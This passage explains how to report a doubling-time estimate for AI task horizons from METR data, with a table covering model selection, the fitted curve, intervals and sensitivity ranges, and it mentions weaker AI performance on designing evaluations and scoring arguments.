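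METR's November 2026 update also found that AI performance differed between kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A bootstrap can't detect such differences because it only resamples tasks already in the suite.

### What to report with a doubling time

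A doubling time is much easier to judge if the analyst publishes the choices behind it. The right-hand column lists those choices for the seven-model example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Points used | Seven AI models, with a release date and a 50% horizon for each |
| Window | 14 March 2023 to 24 November 2025 |
| Selection rule | Record-setting models on METR's January 2026 suite, not a complete set |
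| Curve | Exponential, fitted to log horizons by least squares; 131 days |
| Interval, and what it varies | 96–206 days, from the scatter of the AI models around the line |
| Leave-one-out range | 104–137 days; GPT-4 matters most |
| Range over start dates | 90–131 days, using at least five models |
| Range over end dates | 125–144 days, ending with any record in the example from o3 to Claude Opus 4.6 |
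| Lower bounds | None in this window; Claude Mythos Preview would need censored regression |
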